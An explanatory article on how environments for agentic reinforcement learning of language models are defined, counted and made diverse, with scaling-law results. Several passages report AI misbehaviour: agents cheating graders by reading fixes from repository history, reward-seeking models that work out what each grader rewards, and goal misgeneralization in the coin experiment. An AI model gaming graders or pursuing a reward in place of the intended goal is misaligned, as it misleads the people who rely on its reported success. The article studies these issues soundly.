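# Environment Diversity in Agentic Reinforcement Learning: What It Means and How to Measure It

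## What an environment is and how environments can differ

Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) trains language models by trial and reward on tasks that take many actions. The model uses tools to edit code, search the web or operate an app. A grader scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the software the model acts in, including the grader. Developers of AI agents and their vendors often report how many environments they have, but that number doesn't show how much the environments differ. The differences matter because training on varied environments may produce agents that handle unfamiliar tasks well. It may also produce agents that pursue the same aims across settings, including aims nobody meant to give them.

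### One training episode

In one example of an environment, a model receives general instructions, a list of tools and a bug report from an open-source Python project. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command that lists the project's files, generation stops. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the call in a sealed copy of the project and adds the output to the model's text. The model then continues writing with that output in view. According to Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, this loop can end when the model announces that it has finished, runs out of permitted steps or passes a set of tests. A grader then scores the attempt. In this example, it runs a set of hidden tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

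The trainer runs the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the project so that one attempt's edits cannot disturb another's. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts with each other. In the notation of Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

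$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets roughly +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing ones less so. It leaves out whatever the tools returned, as *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes, so that the update depends only on the agent's own actions. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

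One reward covers the whole attempt, so when the attempt passes, the algorithm raises the probability of everything the model wrote. That includes the search that found the bug, steps that led nowhere, and any speculation about what the tests would check.

### The formal definition

Li and colleagues, whose paper is a survey of environments for language-model agents, define an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing everything:

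$$\mathcal{E} = \langle S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma \rangle$$

For the bug report, the letters stand for the following.

- $S$ is the set of states: every condition that the project's files and running programs could be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the tool calls open to the agent.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the transition rule, the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$.
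- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each. Listing the files shows their names and not what is in them, so the agent has to work from the history of all it has seen and done.
- $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training looks for the policy (the rule that turns a history into probabilities over actions) with the highest expected discounted reward.

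This definition has no separate symbol for the task, which is specified partly by the reward and partly by the starting state. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines the task separately. It treats an environment as a set of executable rules covering states, actions, transitions, observations and feedback signals, and a task inside it as a tuple $x = (g, c, \rho_0, v)$ of goal, constraints, starting conditions and a verifier that checks for success. This splits the grader, since the channel that delivers scores belongs to the environment while the check for a particular bug belongs to the task. The split fits practice reasonably well because one test runner can serve thousands of bugs.

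*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction between world, structure and content. The world is the underlying repository, document collection, app or site. Structure has four parts: the tool interface (the form of $A$), the format of the state (the form of $S$), the rules of change, including the form of observations and error messages ($P$ and $O$), and the grader's interface. In the paper, two environments count as structurally identical if they have the same signature, a code computed from these four parts that changes whenever one of them does. Content is everything else, such as random seeds, starting data and the wording of problems. For example, two repositories used with the same editing tool and test runner are different worlds with the same structure. Adding a second bug report for the first repository changes only the content.

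The harness has no letter either, and its place is awkward. Wolfe counts the trimming of long error messages as the harness's job. He and colleagues count a Python tool that cuts printed output off at 200 characters as a structurally distinct environment. The model may read the same shortened text in both cases. Zhang and colleagues offer a way out, which is to define the environment from the agent's side by the probability of the next observation $o'$ and signal $y$ given the history $h$ and the action $a$:

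$$K_E(o', y \mid h, a)$$

Anything that changes these probabilities makes the environment different, regardless of which software causes the change. On this reading, if we treat the model's weights as the agent, the harness is part of the environment, even though engineers usually build the two separately.

### Six dimensions of difference

Six dimensions cover most of the differences between environments for language-model agents. The clearest way to explain each dimension is to compare two environments that differ, as far as possible, only in that dimension.

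*Domain* is the subject matter. Li and colleagues sort environments into eight domains, including games, code, deep research and graphical interfaces. Environments in different domains often differ in other ways too. A game and a code repository, for example, also have different tools, graders and dynamics. A pair of environments that differ only in domain takes some work to construct. Both could have the same search tool, questions that need equally many lookups and a grader that matches short answers, with one searching an encyclopaedia and the other a collection of court judgments.

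For *tools*, He and colleagues built usable pairs of environments. In one coding environment the agent edits a file by replacing a range of lines, and in another it must rewrite the whole file. The repository, the bug and the tests can stay the same. They also paired a server that has a single Python tool with one that has three tools (Python, an equation solver and a unit checker) and requires the agent to pass outputs from one tool to the next. This second pair isolates the effect of tools less well, because chaining them probably also lengthens the task.

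*Grader type* is the way an environment turns an attempt into a reward. Two otherwise identical environments might score a bug fix differently, one with hidden tests and the other with a language model that reads the fix and judges whether it works. Graders can also differ in smaller ways. Wolfe describes ToRL, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Its developers tried a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with and without a further penalty of −0.5 for code that would not run. The penalty did not help, and they suspected that it made the model too cautious about writing code. Some differences are more superficial still. He and colleagues' signature changes when tox replaces pytest (both are tools for running Python tests), although the switch may change only the format of the report, not the verdicts.

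*Dynamics* are the rules by which actions change the state. Li and colleagues use the example of Frozen Lake, a small grid game with a slippery setting in which a step in one direction sometimes lands the player on a different neighbouring square. Turning this setting off changes the dynamics but leaves the map, moves and goal the same. He and colleagues compare a Python tool that clears all variables after each call with one that keeps them. An agent used to the second tool will write code that crashes in the first.

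*Horizon* is the number of steps an agent needs between the start of a task and its reward. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), another survey, describes a task generator called TaskCraft that can lengthen the chain of tool calls a question requires. Two questions about the same documents differ in horizon if one takes one search and the other takes four. ToRL is a rougher example. Its developers capped the model at one run of code per problem in most experiments and at two in others, and allowing the second run moderately improved results but made training much slower. The example is rougher because a cap limits how long an attempt can be, which is weak evidence of how many steps the task needs.

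The *success criterion* is what counts as completing the task, regardless of what kind of grader checks it. For example, two copies of a platform game could have the same levels and controls, but one rewards the agent for picking up a coin and the other for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both copies reward the same attempts, and the agent can't tell by playing which copy it is in.

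### Three things called environment scaling

Papers that report "scaling environments" may mean any of three things, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish by what each adds to training. Trajectory scaling adds attempts: the agent tries the same bug 64 times instead of 8. Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions under fixed rules, such as more bugs in the same project. Environment scaling proper adds new rules, which change the available actions, their effects, the observations or the feedback. In their notation, the three enlarge $p(\tau \mid E, x)$, $p(x \mid E)$ and $p(E)$ respectively, where $E$ is the environment, $x$ is the task and $\tau$ is the record of one attempt. New environments bring new tasks and attempts, but new tasks or attempts do not bring new environments.

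New code is no guarantee of new rules, so Zhang and colleagues add a behavioural test. Let $z_t$ be what the agent observes, does and receives as feedback at step $t$. The distance between two environments over $H$ steps is

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is a chosen set of probing policies and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In words: send many kinds of agent through both environments, and take the agent whose records differ most. A distance of zero means that none of the chosen agents could tell the two apart.

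The definition does not clearly separate a new environment from a new task. A command that lists files returns different names in different repositories, so every change of content would seem to create a new environment. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating starting conditions as part of the task. But an entire repository could then count as a starting condition of one generic command-line environment, and a thousand repositories would be a thousand tasks. Zhang and colleagues classify InfiniteWeb, a system that generates websites, as task scaling because it does not provide reusable environments with a changed interface or changed dynamics. He and colleagues treat a new site as a new world, and they measured the steepest gains from this kind of variety. Anyone comparing two reported environment counts therefore needs to know which convention each follows.

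A set of puzzle games best illustrates the difference between new tasks and new rules. *Witness* (2026) describes training an agent on fixed boards and testing it on unseen boards of the same games. The performance gap between familiar and unseen boards did not grow during training, and the paper concludes that varying the boards is unnecessary and that the focus should be on varying the rules. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the agent did not always improve on the familiar boards. After ten training steps, the average number of levels it completed on them rose from 1.19 to 6.44 in one game but fell from 2.81 to 2.50 in another, where there was no gain to carry over to unseen boards. The test also shows only that fixed boards did no visible harm, not that extra boards would add nothing.

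Zhang and colleagues support new rules with an argument rather than an experiment. They largely concede that when an agent will work with one stable interface, more tasks under the existing rules can deliver most of the benefit. New rules matter when the agent must adapt to rules it has not seen.

### How two surveys define diversity

Li and colleagues treat diversity as a property of a finished collection of environments. They count it as one of four marks of quality, along with correctness, complexity and fidelity, and take it to mean broad coverage of tasks, states, tools and language without redundancy. Most of the methods they report discard environments whose descriptions are too similar, group candidates into clusters, or keep track of tool categories. They also say that researchers have studied diversity much less than correctness.

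Huang and colleagues define an environment by its role in a process in which it generates tasks, the agent carries them out, and feedback follows. Diversity belongs to the task generation stage and is meant to stop agents from overfitting to particular patterns of action. They distinguish diversity of tasks within an environment from diversity of environments and lean towards the second, partly because work they cite suggests that simple tasks in complex environments may teach agents more than complex tasks in simple ones. They also expect each further environment to add less than the last.

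Neither definition yields a number, such as an effective number of environments (how many equally common, wholly distinct environments would be as varied as the actual set). Neither includes differences between graders in diversity, which is a more serious gap when comparing goals. Huang and colleagues handle feedback in a separate stage, and Li and colleagues discuss the reliability of verifiers under correctness. A collection with hundreds of tools and dozens of domains could therefore count as diverse under both definitions and still reward every attempt in the same way.

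### General competence and general goals

The claim that varied training makes agents generalize can mean two things. One is that the agent gains general competence, so it succeeds in held-out environments, which developers kept out of training. The other is that the agent acquires a general goal, which it pursues across many settings, including some it never trained in.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail to generalize. In capability misgeneralization the agent acts incompetently in a new setting, while in goal misgeneralization it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. For example, one trained agent kept efficiently collecting keys in a test where most keys no longer had a box to open. The two failures also have different remedies. If an agent plans using a learned model of how the world works and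 a learned model of what is rewarding, improving the world model should reduce incompetence. But if the reward model is biased, a better world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The platform game from the six dimensions comes from a real experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on agents that trained with the coin at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well and ran to the end, whether or not they picked it up. Zhang and colleagues' behavioural distance would be zero between a version of the training game whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level, since no agent could produce different records in them. The measure would therefore treat the two versions as one environment, even though the difference between them is what matters when studying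 which goal the agent acquires.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) turns the distinction into a definition that requires two measurements. The agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the test setting, perhaps after some tuning, and its untuned behaviour must fit some other goal. A success rate in a held-out environment is only one measurement, and a high rate shows that the agent can and does produce what that grader rewards. This result is consistent with any goal that would lead to the same behaviour there.

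*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model with the goals its developers intended act identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The usual way to correct a wrong goal is to add training environments in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work for reward-seeking, because a capable reward-seeker works out what each new grader rewards and scores just as well. Both models would then show the same gains in held-out environments.

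Something an agent learns can transfer widely without being a goal. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A commenter pointed out that generality alone cannot identify reward-seeking, because arithmetic probably generalizes well too. Evidence about an agent's goals has to come from settings where the candidate goals call for different actions, such as a level where the coin is away from the end, or a task where the agent believes that the grader and the user want different things.

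## How published environment counts are made, and how templates inflate them

Developers use "environment" to mean anything from a family of thousands of tasks to a single bug report in its own container (a sealed package of software for the agent to work in). This is partly why published counts range from 147 to more than 200,000.

### What each count counts

In the introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on the model of that name, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announces over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but most of the prompts don't belong to those environments. According to the breakdown later in the report, about 50,000 of the tasks are search questions, 25,000 are coding issues from GitHub and 6,000 are problems to solve by running code in a notebook, all with real tools. The 1,827 synthesized environments, each a database with its own tools, hold only 4,417 tasks,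 about 5% of the total. Dividing the introduction's two figures therefore gives a misleading 47 prompts per environment. DeepSeek also built tens of thousands of what it calls environments for the GitHub issues, each a repository set up for one issue, but didn't include them in the figure of 1,800.

DeepSeek had an agent make the synthesized environments in four steps.

1. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent gathers data from the internet and stores it in a database.
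2. It writes tools for that database, such as a function that lists a city's hotels.
3. It proposes a simple task, along with one program that solves the task and another that checks solutions. The solving program has to go through the tools and may not read the database directly. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent rewrites one program or the other.
4. It makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if the existing ones no longer suffice.

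DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The count of 1,827 does not show how many categories the agent started from. A second travel database with similar tools would raise the count by one, and so would a new kind of work.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, counted each app as one environment. A language model expanded 100 popular domain names into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, the model wrote ten tasks, a database, a set of tools and code to check the results. The resulting collection, AWM, has 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools. To save compute, they trained on only 526 of the environments and 3,315 of the tasks.

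The gap between the tasks that exist and the tasks a model trains on is even larger at the company General Reasoning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks, of which the model trained on 30,509. Some of these environments are whole datasets, such as SWE-Gym, an open collection of about 2,400 GitHub issues that DeepSeek would count as about 2,400 environments.

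The largest numbers come from coding. MiniMax announced that its M2.5 model had trained in hundreds of thousands of environments and gave a figure of more than 200,000 for coding. Each coding environment is probably one pull request (a proposed change to a code project), since *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes building a container for each one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists over 100,000 code tasks and roughly 120,000 environments, so "task" and "environment" mean nearly the same thing there too. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines every task as a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result, so counting environments is the same as counting tasks.

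For code, the number of repositories is a useful second figure. According to *SWE-World* (2026), the tasks in SWE-Gym come from only 11 repositories, or about 218 tasks per repository. The SWE-World dataset has 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories, or about four per repository. Its container count would be zero because it simulates code execution instead of using containers.

Vendors can also choose which unit to count. In a talk published by Sequoia Capital as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks and walks through a legal example. If one such legal world had five apps and 100 tasks, a vendor could count it as 1, 5 or 100 environments in its sales total.

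### From one app to 300 environments

A template is a shared design that yields many environments or tasks when someone fills in different details. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe an Airbnb clone where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A clone like this could multiply as follows, using made-up but modest numbers.

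1. Engineers build the app once, with a function that resets it after each attempt. This is one environment.
2. They write four kinds of request with blanks in them, such as "find the cheapest listing with *n* bedrooms in this city on these dates". Each has a query that works out the right answer from whatever data the app holds, so nobody has to write answers by hand.
3. A script generates five sets of hosts, prices and calendars. Four kinds of request on five sets of data make 20 combinations.
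4. The script fills in the blanks five ways for each combination, which makes 100 tasks.
5. A language model words each task three ways, perhaps one terse, one chatty and one vague. There are now 300 prompts.
6. The developer saves each prompt with its data in a separate container and lists 300 environments.

The buttons, error messages and the way the grader checks answers are the same in all 300. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, this is one environment with many tasks.

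Real pipelines include versions of most of these steps. For app-building tasks, MiniMax's experts write templates called "meta queries" and fill them with programming frameworks, visual styles and required features from prepared lists. For office tasks, MiniMax generates several versions of each request, some more specific than others. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes making more coding tasks from already verified environments, for instance by setting a new task, rewriting the old one or introducing faults.

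Some of these transformations change more than content. MiniMax turns bug fixes into test-writing tasks, where the agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. It also makes code review tasks, where no software needs to run and a language model checks the result. Both kinds of task keep the same repository but change the success criterion, and code review also changes the type of grader. A count of environments shows neither this variety nor the repetition.

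Duplicate filters only partly solve the problem. MiniMax removes near-duplicate requests with MinHash, which estimates how many fragments of text two documents share. This filter would catch two similar wordings of one Airbnb request but not two very different requests to the same app.

The tool interfaces in AWM's environments really do differ. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions across the environments and almost no overlap in tool names. But every environment stores its data in the same kind of database, connects to the agent through the same protocol and assumes that the user has already logged in. Each one also gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and −1 for a badly formatted tool call. Wang and colleagues suspect that this last rule, which pushes the agent to use tools and never to decline, explains the trained models' weakness on a benchmark's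 hallucination tests. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on those tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8, but the smaller and larger models' scores barely changed, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### What buyers pay for

Labs that buy from outside companies pay largely by the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the price is usually $200 to $2,000 per task. Contracts often total six or seven figures a quarter, depending partly on how many tasks they cover, and exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a cloned website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack may cost around $300,000.

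Prices like these encourage reuse. Even at $200 each, the 300 Airbnb tasks would bring in $60,000, three times the price of a typical cloned site. Buyers might well pay less for obvious near-copies, but none of the complaints that Barber and Denain report is about them.

The main complaint is that models can cheat the graders, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the repository. One lab researcher said many cloned websites are too buggy to use. A founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the "number one bottleneck", and a founder also said the difficulty of producing enough tasks at the required standard held back revenue. This suggests that the market rewards quantity, provided each task passes a quality check. The one researcher quoted as asking for diversity wanted tasks of varied difficulty.

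Labs have some reason to be choosier than this. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a task that teaches the model nothing new can waste more than its purchase price. Kourabi and Patel also report that labs want more breadth and more tasks in each domain. However, they believe Anthropic, which works with more than a dozen environment companies, requires those companies to use particular sandbox frameworks in most domains. Standard frameworks make many suppliers easier to manage, but they probably also make the suppliers' environments more alike.

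### Calculating an effective number

Ecologists have long had a similar problem, since a forest with 100 species may consist almost entirely of one. They use a family of formulas called Hill numbers, which give the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual mix. The same formulas give an effective number of environments. Sort the environments into kinds and let $p_i$ be the share that belongs to kind $i$. The Hill number of order $q$ is

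$${}^{q}D = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

A higher $q$ gives less weight to rare kinds. At $q = 0$ the formula counts the kinds. At $q = 1$ the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, the exponential of the Shannon entropy. At $q = 2$ it becomes $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, the inverse Simpson index, where $\sum_i p_i^2$ is the chance that two random draws are of the same kind. If all the kinds are equally common, every $q$ gives the same value.

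Suppose that a developer reports 1,000 environments, of which 900 share one template and 100 are one-offs. There are 101 kinds, one with a share of 0.9 and the others with 0.001 each. The Shannon entropy is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 100 \times 0.001 \ln 0.001 \approx 0.095 + 0.691 = 0.786,$$

and its exponential is about 2.2. The inverse Simpson index is $1/(0.81 + 0.0001)$, or about 1.2. So the same collection has 1,000, 101, 2.2 or 1.2 environments, depending on the measure. Order 1 is probably the best default for training, because order 0 ignores the dominance of the template and order 2 all but ignores the one-offs.

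These figures hold only if training samples every environment equally often. The mix of environments the model learns from depends on the sampling weights, which a developer can change without building new environments.

| Share of training spent on the template | $q = 0$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (every environment equally often) | 101 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 101 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 1% (every kind equally often) | 101 | 101 | 101 |

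In the last row, the model sees each one-off as often as it sees all 900 template environments combined, so it may start to memorize the one-offs. The model also learns nothing from tasks it always fails. If 90 of the one-offs were too hard for it to solve, the remaining 910 environments would have an effective number of about 1.1 at order 1.

Weighting has a large effect on the diversity of Zarov and colleagues' collection. They sort their 147 environments into eight sectors, and 85% of the tasks are in science and education. If training drew tasks at random from the whole pool, the effective number of sectors at order 1 would be about 1.8. They instead choose an environment first and then a task within it, which raises the effective number to about 6.5 if every environment is equally likely. The actual number varied during training because they sampled an environment more often while the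 model's score on it was changing quickly. Sectors are also a crude way to define kinds, because two environments in the same sector may have little in common.

The Vendi score, a measure from machine learning, avoids sorting things into kinds. It uses a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of environments, arranged in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1 and take the place of the shares:

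$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Replacing each entry $K_{ij}/n$ with $\sqrt{p_i p_j}\,K_{ij}$ adds sampling weights to the score. If environments of the same kind have similarity 1 and all other pairs have 0, the score equals the Hill number of order 1, which is 2.2 in the example. This treats the 900 template environments as identical, which is harsh. If the one-offs still have similarity 0 to everything else, the score rises to 5.4 when each pair of template environments has similarity 0.9, and to 87 when each pair has similarity 0.5.

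The result therefore depends heavily on how one measures similarity. AWM's 1,000 environments have a Vendi score close to 1,000 if similarity means overlap in tool names, but a score of 1 if it means having the same reward rule. Wang and colleagues also compared the environments' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, and found an average distance of 0.34 between pairs in a sample of 100. If similarity is one minus this distance and every pair is at the average, 1,000 such environments would score roughly 20. None of these three scores shows whether practice in one environment helps an agent in another.

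### The case for templates

An agent that trains on a single copy of the Airbnb clone could learn that the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon is always listing 412 and earn the reward without searching. New prices and calendars make the memorized answer useless, so the agent can earn the reward only with a method that works on any data.

AWM provides some evidence that more environments from one design can help. When Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 environments, it became much worse at outside benchmarks, probably because it overfitted. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. But every AWM environment has new tools and a new database, so these results are weak evidence about whether rewording or new prices alone would help. A study by He and colleagues measured the value of structural and content changes separately.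 In *Witness*, training on fixed game boards did no visible harm, so memorization may not always be a serious problem.

A larger collection of environments does not always produce a better agent. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on EnvScaler, which has 191 environments, beat the one trained on the larger AWM collection on a customer service benchmark, 39.4% to 33.5%, but scored far lower on a tool-calling test, 36.8 to 65.9. Wang and colleagues think the tasks used to build EnvScaler may overlap with the customer service benchmark.

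Templates also let developers control difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always, and several asked for a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%. One wanted a smooth range of difficulty, and one said that tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills. A template can meet all of these requests. Adding a minimum rating and free cancellation to the Airbnb request makes it harder without changing anything else. MiniMax does something similar with command-line tasks by removing hints from the instructions. It grades every version with the same tests, then favours versions with fewer hints and lower pass rates.

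Cost is the most obvious advantage. Wang and colleagues spent about $57 per 100 AWM environments, less than the low-end vendor price for a single task. This somewhat overstates AWM's advantage, since its apps have no visual interface and many are faulty. Two language models reviewing a sample of 100 environments found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked.

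One-off environments take a lot of work to maintain as well as to build. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during their training run, many of them to stop the model from cheating. When variants share a grader, one repair can fix them all, but a flaw can also affect every variant. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-Gym exposed the original fix in the project's version history, and an agent that learns to look there can cheat on many tasks.

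## A scaling study that separates new worlds, new structures and new content

Varying one kind of difference at a time and measuring how much the agent improves can help settle which differences an effective number of environments should count. He et al. did this for new worlds, structures, content and tasks, and for repeated attempts at the same task, to learn how developers should divide a fixed budget. In their opening example, two runs used the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same amount of computing, but dividing the data budget differently changed the success rate by 14 percentage points.

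### How the signature works

He and colleagues counted environments by structural signature, the code that changes whenever an environment's tools, state format, rules of change or grader interface change. They generated candidates with tools such as Wang and colleagues' AWM and discarded those with repeated signatures. For mathematics problems solved with Python, this left 256 environments from 2,048 candidates. Of these, 94 differed in their tools, 88 had matching tools but a different state format, and 74 differed only in their rules of change. Exactly one candidate in eight was also kept in the software, web and app domains, which looks more like a chosen pool size than a natural rate of duplication.

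A signature describes an environment's design, so two programs that store their state differently can have different signatures even if they respond identically to every action. Zhang et al. would treat those programs as one environment. He et al. partly checked for such cases by comparing what the same sequences of three tool calls returned in environments that shared a tool name. The type of result differed for 33% of sequences in mathematics and 60% in apps. Most environments therefore seem to differ in ways an agent could notice, although these are averages and some pairs may still behave identically.

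They also replaced the raw count with two effective numbers, including the Hill number of order 1. This barely changed the measured benefit of adding environments, probably because the signature had already removed the duplicates.

The boundary between content and tasks is less clear. He et al. give a new competition problem as an example of new content, but they also count a new problem as a new task, and they report very different benefits for new content and new tasks. Their figure for content comes from a narrower test, which kept the signature fixed and increased only the number of random seeds, from 8 to 256.

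### The fitted law

The study converts an agent's success rate $p$ on a held-out test into a loss, $L = -\ln p$. A success rate of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 25% gives 1.39, and a perfect score gives zero. He and colleagues then fit

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where $D$ is the number of worlds, tasks or whatever else they are varying, $K$ sets the scale, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large $D$ became. They estimate $L_\infty$ at about 0.10, equivalent to a success rate of 90%. The rest, $L - L_\infty$, is the reducible loss. Doubling $D$ multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$, so a larger exponent means a faster improvement.

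This measure counts only success, so an agent that fixes a bug and one that passes the tests without fixing it have the same loss. He et al. acknowledge that agents with similar success rates may differ in safety and in how severe their failures are.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained them with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to predict rewards. The tests differ in how unfamiliar they are to the agent:

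| Domain | Worlds in the training pool | Test | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python | 1 tool server | Competition and textbook-style problems | Problems |
| Software | 11 repositories | 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified | Repositories and issues |
| Web | 5 sites | 240 tasks on the same 5 sites | Tasks |
| Apps | 9 apps, plus a text-based household simulator | AppWorld test tasks | Tasks and, supposedly, some apps |

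The software test is the cleanest because its training issues come from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), which reports choosing repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench.

To measure the effect of the number of environments in mathematics, He and colleagues trained separate models on 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 environments. Every run used the same 10,240 tasks and 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, and the model made eight attempts at each pairing. The number of pairings per environment therefore fell from 32,000 with 8 environments to 1,000 with 256. Total compute varied by about 4% across runs. This design rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that larger pools help only by providing more training.

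The exponents in this domain were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Of the three, only attempts required more compute to increase. When He and colleagues equalized compute, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08. They found the same ranking in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain that they tested, including smaller checks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a search domain, but they print the exponents for only 13.

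### What a doubling is worth

"Environments" in those results can mean new worlds, new structures or both. He et al. separated the two and estimated the exponents in the table below. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| What increases | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss per doubling | Increase needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 5 times |
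| Structures | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% | 13 to 18 times |
| Repeated attempts | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |
| Content | 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times |

The increases for attempts and content are far outside the measured range and only show how flat those curves are. Structures and tasks are too close to rank.

Suppose an agent succeeds 25% of the time, so its reducible loss is about 1.29. Cutting that loss by 26% would raise the success rate to 35%, while cutting it by 5% would raise it to only 27%. This example overstates both gains, because it assumes that one quantity accounts for the entire reducible loss. In the study's full formula, worlds, tasks and attempts each have their own term, and doubling one of them shrinks only that term.

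Some of the success rates that He and colleagues report do not fit the exponent for mathematics. In a calibration before the main experiments, doubling the pool from 128 to 256 environments raised success from 30.4% to 31.2%, a slope of only 0.03. The main results give a slope of 0.37 for the same doubling, which would have raised success from 30.4% to about 40%. Different settings for tasks and attempts might explain some of the difference, but He and colleagues still found an exponent of 0.36 after cutting the other quantities to a quarter. In another comparison, specially constructed pools of 16 and 48 environments scored 27.8% and 31.6%, and a pool of 256 scored 34.5%. The slope from 16 to 256 is about 0.07, no higher than the exponent for content.

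He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values. For mathematics, even the gap between the exponents for structure and content looks uncertain. The results for software repositories are more consistent with the fitted law.

### 128 environments from 11 repositories

The 128 environments in the largest software pool came from only 11 repositories, with roughly 12 structural variants each. Variants of the same repository differed in features such as the test runner and the editing tool.

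This pool grew mostly by adding repositories, whose number rose about 11-fold over the sweep, while the number of variants per repository rose only about 1.5-fold. He and colleagues therefore interpret the software exponent for environments, 0.39, as a blend in which worlds have a weight of 0.87 and structures 0.13. The blend predicts 0.42, close to the measured 0.39. In mathematics, where the only world is a Python tool server, the environment exponent reflects structure alone.

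To separate the effects of worlds and variants directly, He and colleagues kept the total at 64 environments and used more worlds with fewer variants of each. They matched compute, tasks and attempts across the comparisons. The table below shows the success rates. The web column stops at four because there were only five sites.

| Domain | 1 world, 64 variants | 2 worlds, 32 variants | 4 worlds, 16 variants | 8 worlds, 8 variants |
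|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 18.0% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Apps | 28.1% | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Web | 24.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% | – |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that a count of environments can mislead. Each of the four software pools would be reported as 64 environments with distinct structures, yet the model trained on the best pool solved nearly 50% more issues than the model trained on the worst.

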